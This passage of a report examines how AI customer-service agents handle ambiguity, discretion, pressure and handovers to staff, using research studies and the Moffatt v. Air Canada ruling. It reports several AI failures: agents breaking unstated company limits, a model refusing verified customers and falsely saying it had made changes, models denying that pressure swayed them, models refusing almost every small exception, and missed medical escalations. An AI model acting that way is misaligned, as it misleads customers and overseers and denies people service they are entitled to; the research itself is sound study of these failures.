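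When Huang and colleagues left out the limits, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about the same as with full instructions. But every completed run broke at least one of the unstated limits, which the completion rate did not show. Asking the customer would not help with this kind of gap, because she doesn't know the company's rules. The company has to put them in the agent's instructions.

A correct result may also be a lucky guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites for users whose surroundings they see from a first-person view. Reviewers examined successful runs on ambiguous requests to see whether the agent had enough information when it chose. At least two readings of the request were still possible in 20 of 23 successes for one model, Terra, and in 18 of 21 for Gemini. A company that measures only outcomes would count all of these successes as evidence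 that its agent understands customers.

An agent can also state its assumption and continue, which gives the customer a chance to object. Wen and colleagues tested three research agents on benchmark questions with details removed. All three most often answered without acknowledging the gap, and when they did acknowledge it, they usually stated an assumption rather than asking. In three of four conditions, the missing details hurt answers with a stated assumption more than answers that ignored the gap. The team suggests that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, so this result doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. But stating an assumption doesn't replace asking when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

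Training can make models ask more. On a set of vague and clear instructions, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Models can also ask poor questions. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions and found that the most common was combining several questions in one. GPT-5.2 asked for more information than it needed in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

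*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates doubt about the request from doubt about the action. The model scores how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and must ask the user if the score reaches a set threshold. It scores its confidence in its next action separately. This distinction is useful in customer service because asking the customer can clear up what she wants, but not whether the agent has read the refund rules correctly. The company would still need to compare the scores with real outcomes before relying on them.

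People often fail to ask for clarification too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations between people working together on a task. When an instruction could refer to more than one thing, they rarely asked which and usually acted on an assumption. Language models sometimes did ask. A handover therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will clear up the ambiguity, so staff need to know what the agent found unclear.

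### NatWest's triage agent

The British bank NatWest has built an agent whose main job is to ask questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how it sorts reports of suspicious payments for the bank's specialist teams. A customer who says "I've been robbed" may mean that someone used her card without permission (fraud), that someone tricked her into paying (a scam) or that a shop never delivered what she bought (a dispute). She may not know that the bank treats these differently.

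The agent's instructions set out its role, its standards of behaviour, the order of its investigation and what it must not do. The agent asks a series of questions, summarises the key facts and labels the case "fraud", "scam", "dispute" or "inconclusive". Without the "inconclusive" label, it would have to assign every unclear case to one of the other three. A company can use such a label to trigger a handover. At NatWest, a second language model checks the automated chat for reasons to end it, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist phone line.

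Atreya and colleagues tested the agent on about 3,000 synthetic cases. In each, a language model played a customer, using the transcript of a real phone call and the related transaction records. The agent classified cases more accurately than the bank's old phone menu, with a relative gain of 20.0% using Claude Sonnet 3 and up to 30.6% using GPT-5. The team doesn't report absolute accuracy. If the old menu had classified 60% of cases correctly, a relative gain of 30.6% would bring the agent to about 78%, and it would still misclassify more than one case in five.

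When the bank's experts played the customers, the gain was only 16.0%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the smaller gain fits the earlier evidence that simulated customers are easier to serve than people.

The team also reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers. Precision is the share of handovers that were needed, and recall is the share of needed handovers that took place. With 90% recall, the system would miss one in ten customers who needed a handover. Precision could be much lower in real use, because it depends on what share of customers need one. If half the test cases needed a handover and the system achieved 90% on both measures, it would have transferred 10% of the customers who didn't need one. With the same error rates, if only 5% of real customers needed a handover, 1,000 contacts would lead to 45 needed handovers and 95 unneeded ones, a precision of about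 32%.

These are the developer's own tests. Atreya and colleagues describe the agent as deployed but report no results from live customers, such as how often specialist teams had to send a case to another team or how many customers gave up during the questions.

### Counting questions outside the model

A limit of two questions works only if something enforces it. A model that has to count its own questions may lose track in a long conversation, or ask an extra one because it seems useful. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) describes a financial platform's customer service system that enforces such a limit in ordinary program code. The language model reads the conversation, the relevant help articles and any applicable business rules, then chooses to answer, ask a question or hand over. The code counts clarifying questions and handover requests, and prevents the model from asking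 another question once it reaches the limit. The code also determines whether a handover request leads to a handover, so a single keyword is not always enough to trigger one.

The counts reset when the customer changes the subject. This is sensible, since a customer with a new problem shouldn't go straight to a person because an earlier problem was confusing. But if the model wrongly detects a change of subject, the customer may face another round of questions about the same problem. A second count that never resets during the contact would prevent this.

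Wu and colleagues don't publish their limits and haven't yet fully measured whether the agent asks at the right times. They did train the model on 117 corrected decisions. In 53 of these, it had chosen the wrong help article when it should have asked a question, and in 26 it had asked a question when a suitable article was available. After training, the system handled 181 of 200 separate test conversations correctly, up from 173. In one test conversation, a customer wrote "Unfreeze my withdrawal". The model responded with a generic question before training and chose the article on withdrawal restrictions afterwards.

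After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of the new system's conversations and 79.00% of the older one's correct, in samples of 1,508 conversations each. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points rather than by random assignment, so the two groups may have had different problems. The comparison also covers the whole system, so it can't show how much the counters contributed.

The invented insurer allows two questions per decision and four per contact. If it is still unclear after two questions what the customer means by "cancel my trip", the code starts a handover to a staff member, who receives her messages, both questions and the two possible meanings. The policy stays in force until someone finds out which she meant.

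## Discretion and cases with several acceptable outcomes

Even when an AI service agent understands what a customer wants, the company's policy may allow more than one answer. Suppose a customer of the invented travel insurer claims £420 for a hotel room she could not use. The insurer requires claims within 30 days of the customer's return home, but may accept a late one "for good reason". Her claim arrives on day 33, and she explains that she spent five of the 33 days in hospital. Nobody disputes the facts, but the insurer could defend either paying or refusing.

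### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance, like a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. A standard requires a quality, such as reasonableness, and someone has to judge whether a particular case has it. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill on a grocery store floor. The law requires the store to clean it up with reasonable care but doesn't set a time limit.

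"Within 30 days" is a rule, and "reasonable in the circumstances" is a standard. If the insurer had only the 30-day rule, it would reject the claim as late. With only the standard, someone would have to decide whether 33 days is reasonable for a person who spent five of them in hospital. The insurer's policy adds a standard, "for good reason", to the 30-day rule.

Rules take more work to write than standards but less work to apply, because the writer has to think through the cases beforehand. Standards leave that thinking to whoever applies them. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) credits this comparison to the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. It follows that a vague phrase in a company's instructions to an AI agent gives the agent discretion, even if no manager meant it to have any.

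### The two-staff test

A company can check whether a decision involves discretion by asking if two competent staff members with the same facts would make different choices that are both acceptable.

One staff member might pay the £420 because the hospital stay explains the delay, while another might refuse because the customer had 25 other days to write. If their manager would sign off on either answer, the decision involves discretion. But a colleague who refuses because he thinks the policy forbids all exceptions is mistaken, and the insurer should correct him. As with the two reviewers' labels, if two people still disagree after seeing each other's reasons, that suggests discretion rather than a mistake.

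People may disagree about a request because either answer is acceptable or because some of them have misread the policy. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a survey that shows both kinds of disagreement. It gave 303 people a policy and a request that broke it. When an address was 0.01 miles outside a delivery area, 59.6% approved the delivery. Two participants picked at random would have disagreed about 48% of the time, and a manager could accept either answer. In another scenario, a company accepted returns of shirts only in their original condition, and 72.7% would process the return of a shirt that had arrived torn. A manager might well regard the refusals as a misreading of the policy, because the shirt was still in the condition in which the customer received it.

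People also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, such as what "unused condition" means for a particular product. Two people marked the plausible outcomes for ten of its return requests and disagreed substantially. Someone responsible for the policy should therefore answer the second half of the test.

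### A new rule, bounded authority or a person

When a case has several acceptable outcomes, a company can write a rule for it, give the AI agent limited authority to decide, or reserve the decision for a person.

A new rule suits cases that are common and alike. The invented insurer could extend the 30-day limit by the number of days the customer spent in hospital, if she can prove she was admitted. The customer with the £420 claim would then have until day 35, and the agent could accept her claim without using discretion. If the rule costs £600 to write and test, and each handover costs £8, the rule pays for itself after 75 cases. That takes five months at 15 such claims a month, but more than 37 years if the reason for claiming late comes up only twice a year.

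Some evidence suggests that rules help. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents a fixed rule for each ambiguity, the agents' average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

However, every rule has edge cases, and the exceptions can pile up. The insurer might exclude planned hospital stays, then have to add back those prolonged by complications. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that language models misapplied exceptions nested three levels deep in an invented law. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can apply written policies to conversations. When the rules had exceptions, most models' errors came mainly from those exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because of one related phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out.

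Ordinary program code can apply nested exceptions reliably if it has the right facts. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) proposes writing policies in formal logic, partly because a different tone or rule order can change a language model's decision. The insurer's agent could collect the dates and leave the deadline to a short program.

Bounded authority suits small decisions where either answer is acceptable. The invented insurer gives its agent a goodwill budget of £50 per case and £3,000 a month, which it can use to waive a fee or accept a small late claim. The agent closes 30,000 contacts a month, so without the monthly limit it could pay out £1.5 million a month at £50 per contact. Program code should enforce both limits, as it does the limit on clarifying questions.

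The monthly limit can also cause unfairness. If the average payment is £30, the budget covers 100 cases. In a month with 150 deserving cases, the money would run out about two-thirds of the way through, and the remaining customers would miss out because they asked later in the month. The insurer therefore sends cases to staff once the budget is spent. It also lets the agent grant exceptions but not refuse them, so any request the agent would turn down goes to a staff member.

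Leaving the choice to a person makes sense when the case is unusual, the sum is large or the decision would set a precedent. This costs the most and takes the longest, but the company doesn't have to foresee the case. The table shows how the insurer would treat three claims that each arrive three days late.

| Reason for the delay | Amount | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer was in hospital for five days | £420 | AI service agent | The new rule extends the deadline |
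| The customer's phone broke abroad | £38 | AI service agent | No rule applies, but the goodwill budget covers it |
| The customer's child was in hospital | £420 | Staff member | No rule applies, and the sum is above the limit |

### How consistently language models apply a policy

Customers with the same case should get much the same treatment, so the size of the agent's budget should depend partly on how consistent the agent is. Agents can be inconsistent even when the rules determine the outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, in one set of service tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 64% of attempts but completed only 46% of the tasks correctly in all four attempts. With a system called ToolGuard added, it succeeded in fewer attempts (57.5%) but completed more of the tasks correctly all four times (52%).

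When an AI agent repeats a task, the details it enters tend to vary more than the steps it takes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, runs of the same task scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for the details entered into those tools. In customer service, such a detail could be the amount of a refund.

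The differences are larger when the policy is ambiguous. Borkakoty and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5, serve simulated customers in 400 return scenarios. Each model could refuse, pass the customer to a person, or offer a full refund, partial refund, gift card or replacement. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% all four outcomes differed. Outcomes also varied when the team ran each model three times on a sample of the scenarios. Pairs of runs had the same outcome 69.5% of the time for the most consistent model and 28.6% for the least consistent.

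Some of this variation may come from the method, since the simulated customers could phrase things differently on each run and the automatic judge matched people's labels for the type of outcome only 56% of the time. But *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found disagreement when five models judged whether responses followed 56 broadly worded rules. For several rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85% of scenarios.

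Average scores can hide these differences. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated 100 complaints five times each with three models, and average fairness scores varied little. The averages in *DRIP-R* were also stable.

Models may also be consistently too strict. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave the requests from their survey to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. People's answers depended on the size of the violation. Most approved the delivery 0.01 miles outside the area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside. The models refused almost every request, however small the violation. Newer models may be more flexible.

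Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found a slight improvement, but *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), a small study, found that the share of decisions matching the human answer fell from 80% to 75%. In one case, about a return without a receipt, the extra reasoning produced a stronger argument for refusing.

Training on people's explanations worked much better. After training on just 50 of them, OpenAI's models made decisions closer to people's, even in scenarios unlike those in training. Training on yes-or-no answers alone helped less. A company that wants its agent to handle exceptions well should therefore record why staff grant them.

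Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 amounts, such as how many weeks a customer may reasonably take to return a product. About half of the people judged what was reasonable and the rest what was ideal. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's judgments of what was reasonable, but varied less. Occasionally, models gave a fixed number where people's answers differed. The models also tended to favour corporations. The team calls these results suggestive, but the findings are a reason for caution when a company's own AI agent decides what counts as "good reason" for a late claim against it.

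### Past decisions as a guide

A company might try to make its agent more consistent by showing it how staff decided similar cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this on refund and claim requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. They wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

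The model then received each request with three similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve", but not the facts, raised its approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 32.7 points. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. He had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when they were marked "approve".

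The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the team removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. The team suggests that a doubtful request may look weaker beside stronger ones.

Past decisions can make an agent more consistent, but they also spread mistakes. If one staff member at the insurer had wrongly refused three late claims, the agent might refuse the next customer because of them. Past cases had much less effect when they resembled a different request under the same policy, at 9 points compared with 43 for closer matches in the same run. The closest matches are therefore the most important to check, because they influence the agent most.

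### Pleading and pressure

New facts should be able to change a decision. If a customer mentions her hospital stay only after the agent has refused her claim, the agent has a reason to reconsider. Repeating a request more forcefully is not a new reason, and an agent that gives in to pressure is unfair to customers who accept the first answer.

Models can resist pressure from customers when a rule is explicit. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models as support agents that were allowed to change account details only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. Simulated customers pressed them to make changes without that confirmation. Five models never made a change in the 960 conversations each had without valid verification. Some of those five readily abandoned correct answers to general knowledge questions under similar pressure.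 How easily a model gives way in conversation is therefore a poor guide to how it will use a company's tools.

The two exceptions were small models. One made the change in 58 of 672 conversations without valid verification. The other rarely did, but it refused about half of the customers whose identity the system had confirmed and falsely told others that it had made changes. All of these tests used one simple yes-or-no rule. A phrase like "for good reason" gives an agent much less guidance.

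Newer models also seem to be firmer in general. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in conversations where a user insisted or pleaded, such as for a doctor's note to cover a sick day he had not taken. Models gave way in 22% of conversations in one set of scenes and 34% in another, and newer models gave way less often. Parikh decided in advance which position the models should keep, and points out that giving way can be reasonable. This is especially true of discretionary decisions, where a firm agent may be too strict.

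A customer's manner may affect the outcome even without deliberate pressure. In *DRIP-R*, simulated customers with anxious or outgoing personalities got slightly better outcomes and agreeable ones slightly worse, though the correlations were very weak, at about 0.1 or less. The agent's style mattered more. All four models refused most often when instructed to be direct and least often when instructed to be very helpful. A company that adds an instruction to set the tone may therefore also change who gets a refund.

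### Whether customers accept a refusal from a machine

Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that customers do not accept bad news from software. In its example, a bank customer whose fee dispute is declined by a staff member may ask for a supervisor and get angry but eventually moves on, whereas most customers declined by a bot will insist on a person, "if only to have someone to argue with". Bain expects that customers may come to accept refusals from bots as they learn that people give the same answer, though this could take many years.

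Bain supports its argument with satisfaction scores, which in US banking and telecommunications are generally between 40 and 50 for simple digital tasks and sometimes below 0 for complex ones. These scores don't separate the effect of refusals from that of other problems. Customers may be unhappy with complex tasks because the software failed, and Bain mentions login problems and confusing interfaces.

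Experiments that compare refusals directly have had different results. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, reports ten studies in which an algorithm or a person made a decision about a customer, such as whether to accept an application. Customers reacted less positively to an acceptance when it came from an algorithm, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Managers had predicted the results wrongly. According to an earlier manuscript of the paper, customers find it easier to take personal credit for a favourable decision when a person made it.

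Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found in *Bad News?* that when an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI rather than a person. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a person. These findings may not apply to a rejected insurance claim, because a customer can turn down a poor offer and shop elsewhere, but doing so is little help to someone whose claim has been rejected. Some other experiments have found customers less satisfied with rejections by AI than by people.

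The experiments and Bain's argument may also be about different things. A customer can be no angrier about a refusal from software than about one from a person, and still want to argue with someone who could reverse it. Huang, Suri and Sénécal (2025), in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes*, conclude from three experiments that consumers don't consider AI a good target for persuasion. If so, some will ask for a person, as Bain predicts, while others will give up without complaining. A company that counts only complaints would miss the second group.

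The reason for the refusal probably matters too. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people object to algorithms making morally relevant trade-offs because they expect the algorithms to maximise some measured outcome. People also objected to human employees who had been trained to decide that way. An insurer would therefore gain little by passing a late claim to a staff member who is only allowed to read out a refusal.

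The invented insurer lets its agent deliver refusals that follow from a fixed rule, as long as it gives the reason and a way to reach a person, which some customers will have a legal right to do. Refusals that involve discretion come from a staff member with the authority to say yes. The agent has no human name or photograph when it refuses a claim, because making an AI seem human can arouse suspicion when the news is unexpectedly bad, according to the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience*.

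### The objection that people are inconsistent too

There is fairly strong evidence that people disagree as much as models do, so reserving discretion for people may not make outcomes any less arbitrary. The people in the survey by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues split almost evenly over the delivery just outside the area, and the people who marked outcomes for *DRIP-R* diverged as strongly as the models. Parikh had three people and six language models label the same 50 conversations, and the people agreed with one another less than the models did. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.46 for the people and 0.66 for the models.

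Human judgment may also vary with background. Patel and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that men and women, or Black and white people, may disagree about whether the same conduct was reasonable. An insurer's decision to accept a late claim could then depend on which staff member reads it.

But greater uniformity would not make a model fair. In the study by Patel and colleagues, the models' answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. A bias in the insurer's agent could affect every contact it closes, not just the customers one biased staff member deals with.

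The argument for a person therefore has to rest on accountability, since the evidence does not show that people judge better. A manager can ask a staff member why she refused the £420, overrule her, and change the policy if her answer reveals a gap in it. A model can also generate a reason, but that reason may leave out what changed its decision. When two of the models tested by Basta and colleagues gave up a correct answer under pressure, their responses denied the user's influence in 16.4% of cases for one model and 30.5% for the other. This measure was among the study's less reliable ones, and people also misreport their reasons.

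Accountability requires someone with the authority to make exceptions to decide how the company will use that authority, either by setting a rule or a budget beforehand or by deciding the case. It doesn't require a person in every case. A company can log all its agent's decisions and change its instructions overnight, which is quicker than retraining a department. But if the agent interprets "for good reason" on its own, without limits, nobody with that authority has decided how to use it.

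The argument also fails if nobody reviews the decisions staff make. At the invented insurer, staff write a one-sentence reason for each exception they grant or refuse, and a manager reads these every three months. In one quarter she finds that staff accepted 41 of the 45 claims that were late because of a hospital stay. She writes the rule that extends the deadline, then reopens the four refused claims.

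## Financial, legal, medical and reputational stakes

The invented travel insurer lets its AI service agent give away £50 without approval but not £420, because a mistake with the larger sum does more damage. Importance alone doesn't justify sending a decision to a person, because staff cost money and make mistakes too. The insurer has to compare the harm from an error with the cost of a handover, and consider how much the handover would improve the decision.

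### The handover threshold

Let p be the agent's probability of deciding a case correctly, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a handover. Suppose for now that staff are always right. If the agent settles the case, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. A handover costs c. The insurer should hand over when

c < (1 − p)L, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

The value 1 − c/L is the handover threshold, the probability of being correct below which the agent should pass the decision to a person. A handover costs the insurer £8. If an error would cost £20, the threshold is 1 − 8/20, or 0.60, and if it would cost £200, the threshold is 0.96. (Asking the customer a question may be cheaper than a handover, but only helps if the customer knows the answer.)

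### When staff can also be wrong

If staff are right with probability q, a handover costs c and still leaves an expected error cost of (1 − q)L. The insurer should then hand over when

c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L, or equivalently p < q − c/L

Suppose the insurer's staff decide 97% of cases correctly.

| Cost of an error | Threshold if staff are always right | Threshold if staff are right 97% of the time |
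|---|---|---|
| £20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| £200 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| £5,000 | 0.998 | 0.968 |

As the cost of an error grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards q but never exceeds it. An agent that is right 97.5% of the time should therefore keep even a £5,000 decision, because handing it over would cost £8 and make an error slightly more likely. High stakes alone justify a handover only when the person decides better than the agent. Otherwise, the reason has to come from the law or the need for someone to be accountable.

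For large losses, the exact size of L hardly affects the threshold. Raising L from £5,000 to £50,000 moves the threshold only from 0.968 to 0.970. The insurer would learn more by comparing its staff with its agent on the same cases. Staff who are right 97% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time when doctors disagree, and the threshold for those cases cannot exceed 0.80.

A person who is no more accurate than the agent can still be useful at an approval gate. Suppose both are right 97% of the time, but the reviewer catches half of the agent's errors and overturns only one in 200 of its correct decisions. Together they are right about 98% of the time. If a review costs £8, it is worth paying for when an error would cost more than about £800.

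### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Researchers studied this choice before companies had AI service agents. In selective prediction, a program answers only when its confidence is high enough. Raising the required confidence reduces errors among the answers but leaves more cases unanswered. The method does not account for how well anyone else would handle those cases.

Learning to defer trains the program together with a rule for passing cases to a particular expert, using examples of where that expert is strong or weak. The program then hands over the cases where the expert has the greatest advantage over it, which aren't always the ones the program is most likely to get wrong. If both are equally likely to get a case wrong, handing it over gains little.

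Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold q − c/L for a small language model that can pass a task to a larger one partway through. He adds the cost of finishing the task, which favours handing over early, when more work remains. For a service agent, that cost is tiny compared with £8 of staff time. Shaikh assumes that the larger model is equally likely to be right on every case, whereas learning to defer does not. He mainly concludes that an accurate estimate of p matters more than a cleverer rule for using it.

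### The thresholds language models apply

A language model that can either act or call for help has some threshold, even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds of eight models from four families in *Act or Escalate?*. Their main tasks used recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan and whether people judged a comment toxic. They treated the recorded decision as correct, so the person was right by definition and the best threshold was 1 − c/L.

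Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. In the prompt, the team usually told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The team compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would hand over half the time.

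This implicit threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100%, which comes from extending a fitted line, means the model would hand over more than half of its cases even if the stated accuracy were 100%. Related models differed widely, with GPT-5-nano at 91% and GPT-5-mini at 53%. A threshold of 53% would roughly suit the invented insurer's £20 errors but would be far too low for its £200 errors.

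The team then removed the accuracy statement and used each model's handovers to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. Overconfidence did not always mean fewer handovers. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but also one of the highest thresholds.

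DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to bring the models closer to the best threshold for handing over. In one test, the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for a handover, so the models should have handed over whenever their chance of being right was below 75%. The table shows how often they made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| Prompt and settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
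|---|---|---|
| No cost information, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B further on worked examples was more effective. Each example took the accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of a handover. Afterwards, the model made the right choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. The tasks included one on film ratings that was not part of the training.

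But when the team removed the accuracy statement, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85%. It then made the right choice only about 84% of the time overall, and 48 to 68% of the time when an error counted as four times as bad as a handover. The training had taught the model the arithmetic, which a company could leave to ordinary program code, but not how to estimate its own chance of being right. In real customer service, no prompt supplies that figure.

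### Whether an agent's confidence can be trusted

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose an agent at the invented insurer overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points. When an error would cost £200, it should hand over the case if its true chance of being right is below 93%, but it does so only if that chance is below 83%. At 85%, it settles the case at an expected cost of £30, although a handover would have cost £14 (£8 plus £6 for staff errors).

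An agent's confidence has to be both well calibrated and lower when the agent is wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which cases to hand over.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, had five small models give confidence scores for decisions about simulated healthcare tasks. Average confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. In a random pair of one right and one wrong decision, the wrong one would have the lower confidence 48 to 77% of the time, depending on the model (chance is 50%). A handover rule based on confidence alone gave no benefit.

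A company can instead train a separate program to predict when its agent is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their program uses the probabilities a language model assigned to its possible answers, the model's stated confidence and whether the model marked the case as inconclusive. With GPT-4o-mini and a set of text posts, the program predicted errors more accurately than the usual single measures, and it sent 148 cases to reviewers instead of 331. On a harder set of videos, it helped some models but not others. It also needs cases that people have already labelled.

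When the moderation model could not decide, it also had to report whether evidence was missing or the policy did not cover the case. This distinction would be useful in customer service because staff can look for missing evidence, whereas a gap in the policy may call for a new rule.

The invented insurer can also estimate p directly by having staff check a sample of each type of decision. If 186 of 200 decisions are correct, p is estimated at 0.93, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.96. That whole range is above the 0.57 threshold for a £20 error, but it includes the 0.93 threshold for a £200 error, so the estimate isn't precise enough for that case. For a £5,000 error, the insurer would need to check about 4,500 decisions to know p to within half a percentage point.

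### Financial loss

The cost of a financial error depends on whether the agent wrongly pays or wrongly refuses. Suppose a customer claims £500 for lost luggage. If the agent wrongly pays, the insurer spends £15 asking for the money back and recovers it in 40% of cases, so the average loss is 0.6 × £500 + £15 = £315.

If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, half the customers appeal, and each appeal costs the insurer £40 in staff time before it pays the claim. The other half give up. On average, the insurer spends £20 per wrong refusal and keeps £250 that it owes, so its accounts show a gain of £230. A threshold based on those accounts would lead the agent to refuse valid claims. The insurer should count the £250 as a loss to customers rather than a gain, which makes the average cost of a wrong refusal £270.

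Bachar and colleagues estimated what reviews and errors cost the company. For reviews, they multiplied reviewers' time by their hourly pay. For errors, they estimated the business lost when customers left because of undetected errors. In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. If reviewers are always right, the threshold is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so a review is worthwhile only when the model has less than about a 36% chance of being right.

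Their formula for the total cost counts the same loss twice, because it adds the loss for each error the company misses and subtracts it for each error the company catches. The dollar savings they report are therefore probably too high. They also acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error, but their calculation uses one fixed figure.

### Legal liability

A wrong answer can leave a company owing money even if the agent takes no action. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, concerned a chatbot's answer about reduced fares for bereaved travellers.

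After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, an airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at the normal price and applied within a week of the first purchase, but the airline would not refund the difference.

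Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

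A company estimating its exposure should multiply the likely award by the chance of a claim, then add the staff time that disputes take. It should also count what customers lose while they wait. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, an employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the tribunal did not order payment until a year later. A company can reverse an error like this cheaply only until the customer acts on it, and Moffatt booked the first flight on the day of the chat.

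Speaking to a person did not prevent Moffatt's loss. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee gave an approximate price for the reduced fare. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying after travel. A handover reduces legal risk only if the staff member knows the rule and thinks to mention it.

According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the ruling established that companies are liable for what their AI systems tell customers. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but companies in other countries should expect customers to make the same argument. PYMNTS also reports that Lloyd's of London began offering insurance in May 2025 against claims caused by underperforming AI products. Such insurance protects the company but does not help a customer who never makes a claim.

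### Medical risk

Customers of a travel insurer sometimes mention symptoms while asking about something else. If the agent misses a warning sign, the customer bears almost all of the harm, and no payment can undo it. The insurer cannot reliably estimate such a loss, but it doesn't have to, because any very large loss puts the threshold close to q. It also needs to choose the right person for these cases, since a nurse will probably recognise an emergency more often than a claims clerk.

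The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests whether models escalate such cases. It contains 400 simulated episodes based on 40 hand-written scenarios, such as a request for more medicine or a call about chest pain. Each scenario has a plain version and four altered ones, in which a key fact is missing, a summary repeats outdated information, sources contradict each other, or a warning sign arrives after the request. The model must answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person.

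The models had instructions to check for these problems and a warning that missed escalations did more harm than unneeded ones. They still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of plain episodes, but in only 78% of those with contradictory information and 69% of those with missing information.

The models often recognised the danger without escalating. In one episode, a patient asked for more thyroid medicine and then reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. One model correctly named these as signs of too much thyroid hormone, then asked for clarification.

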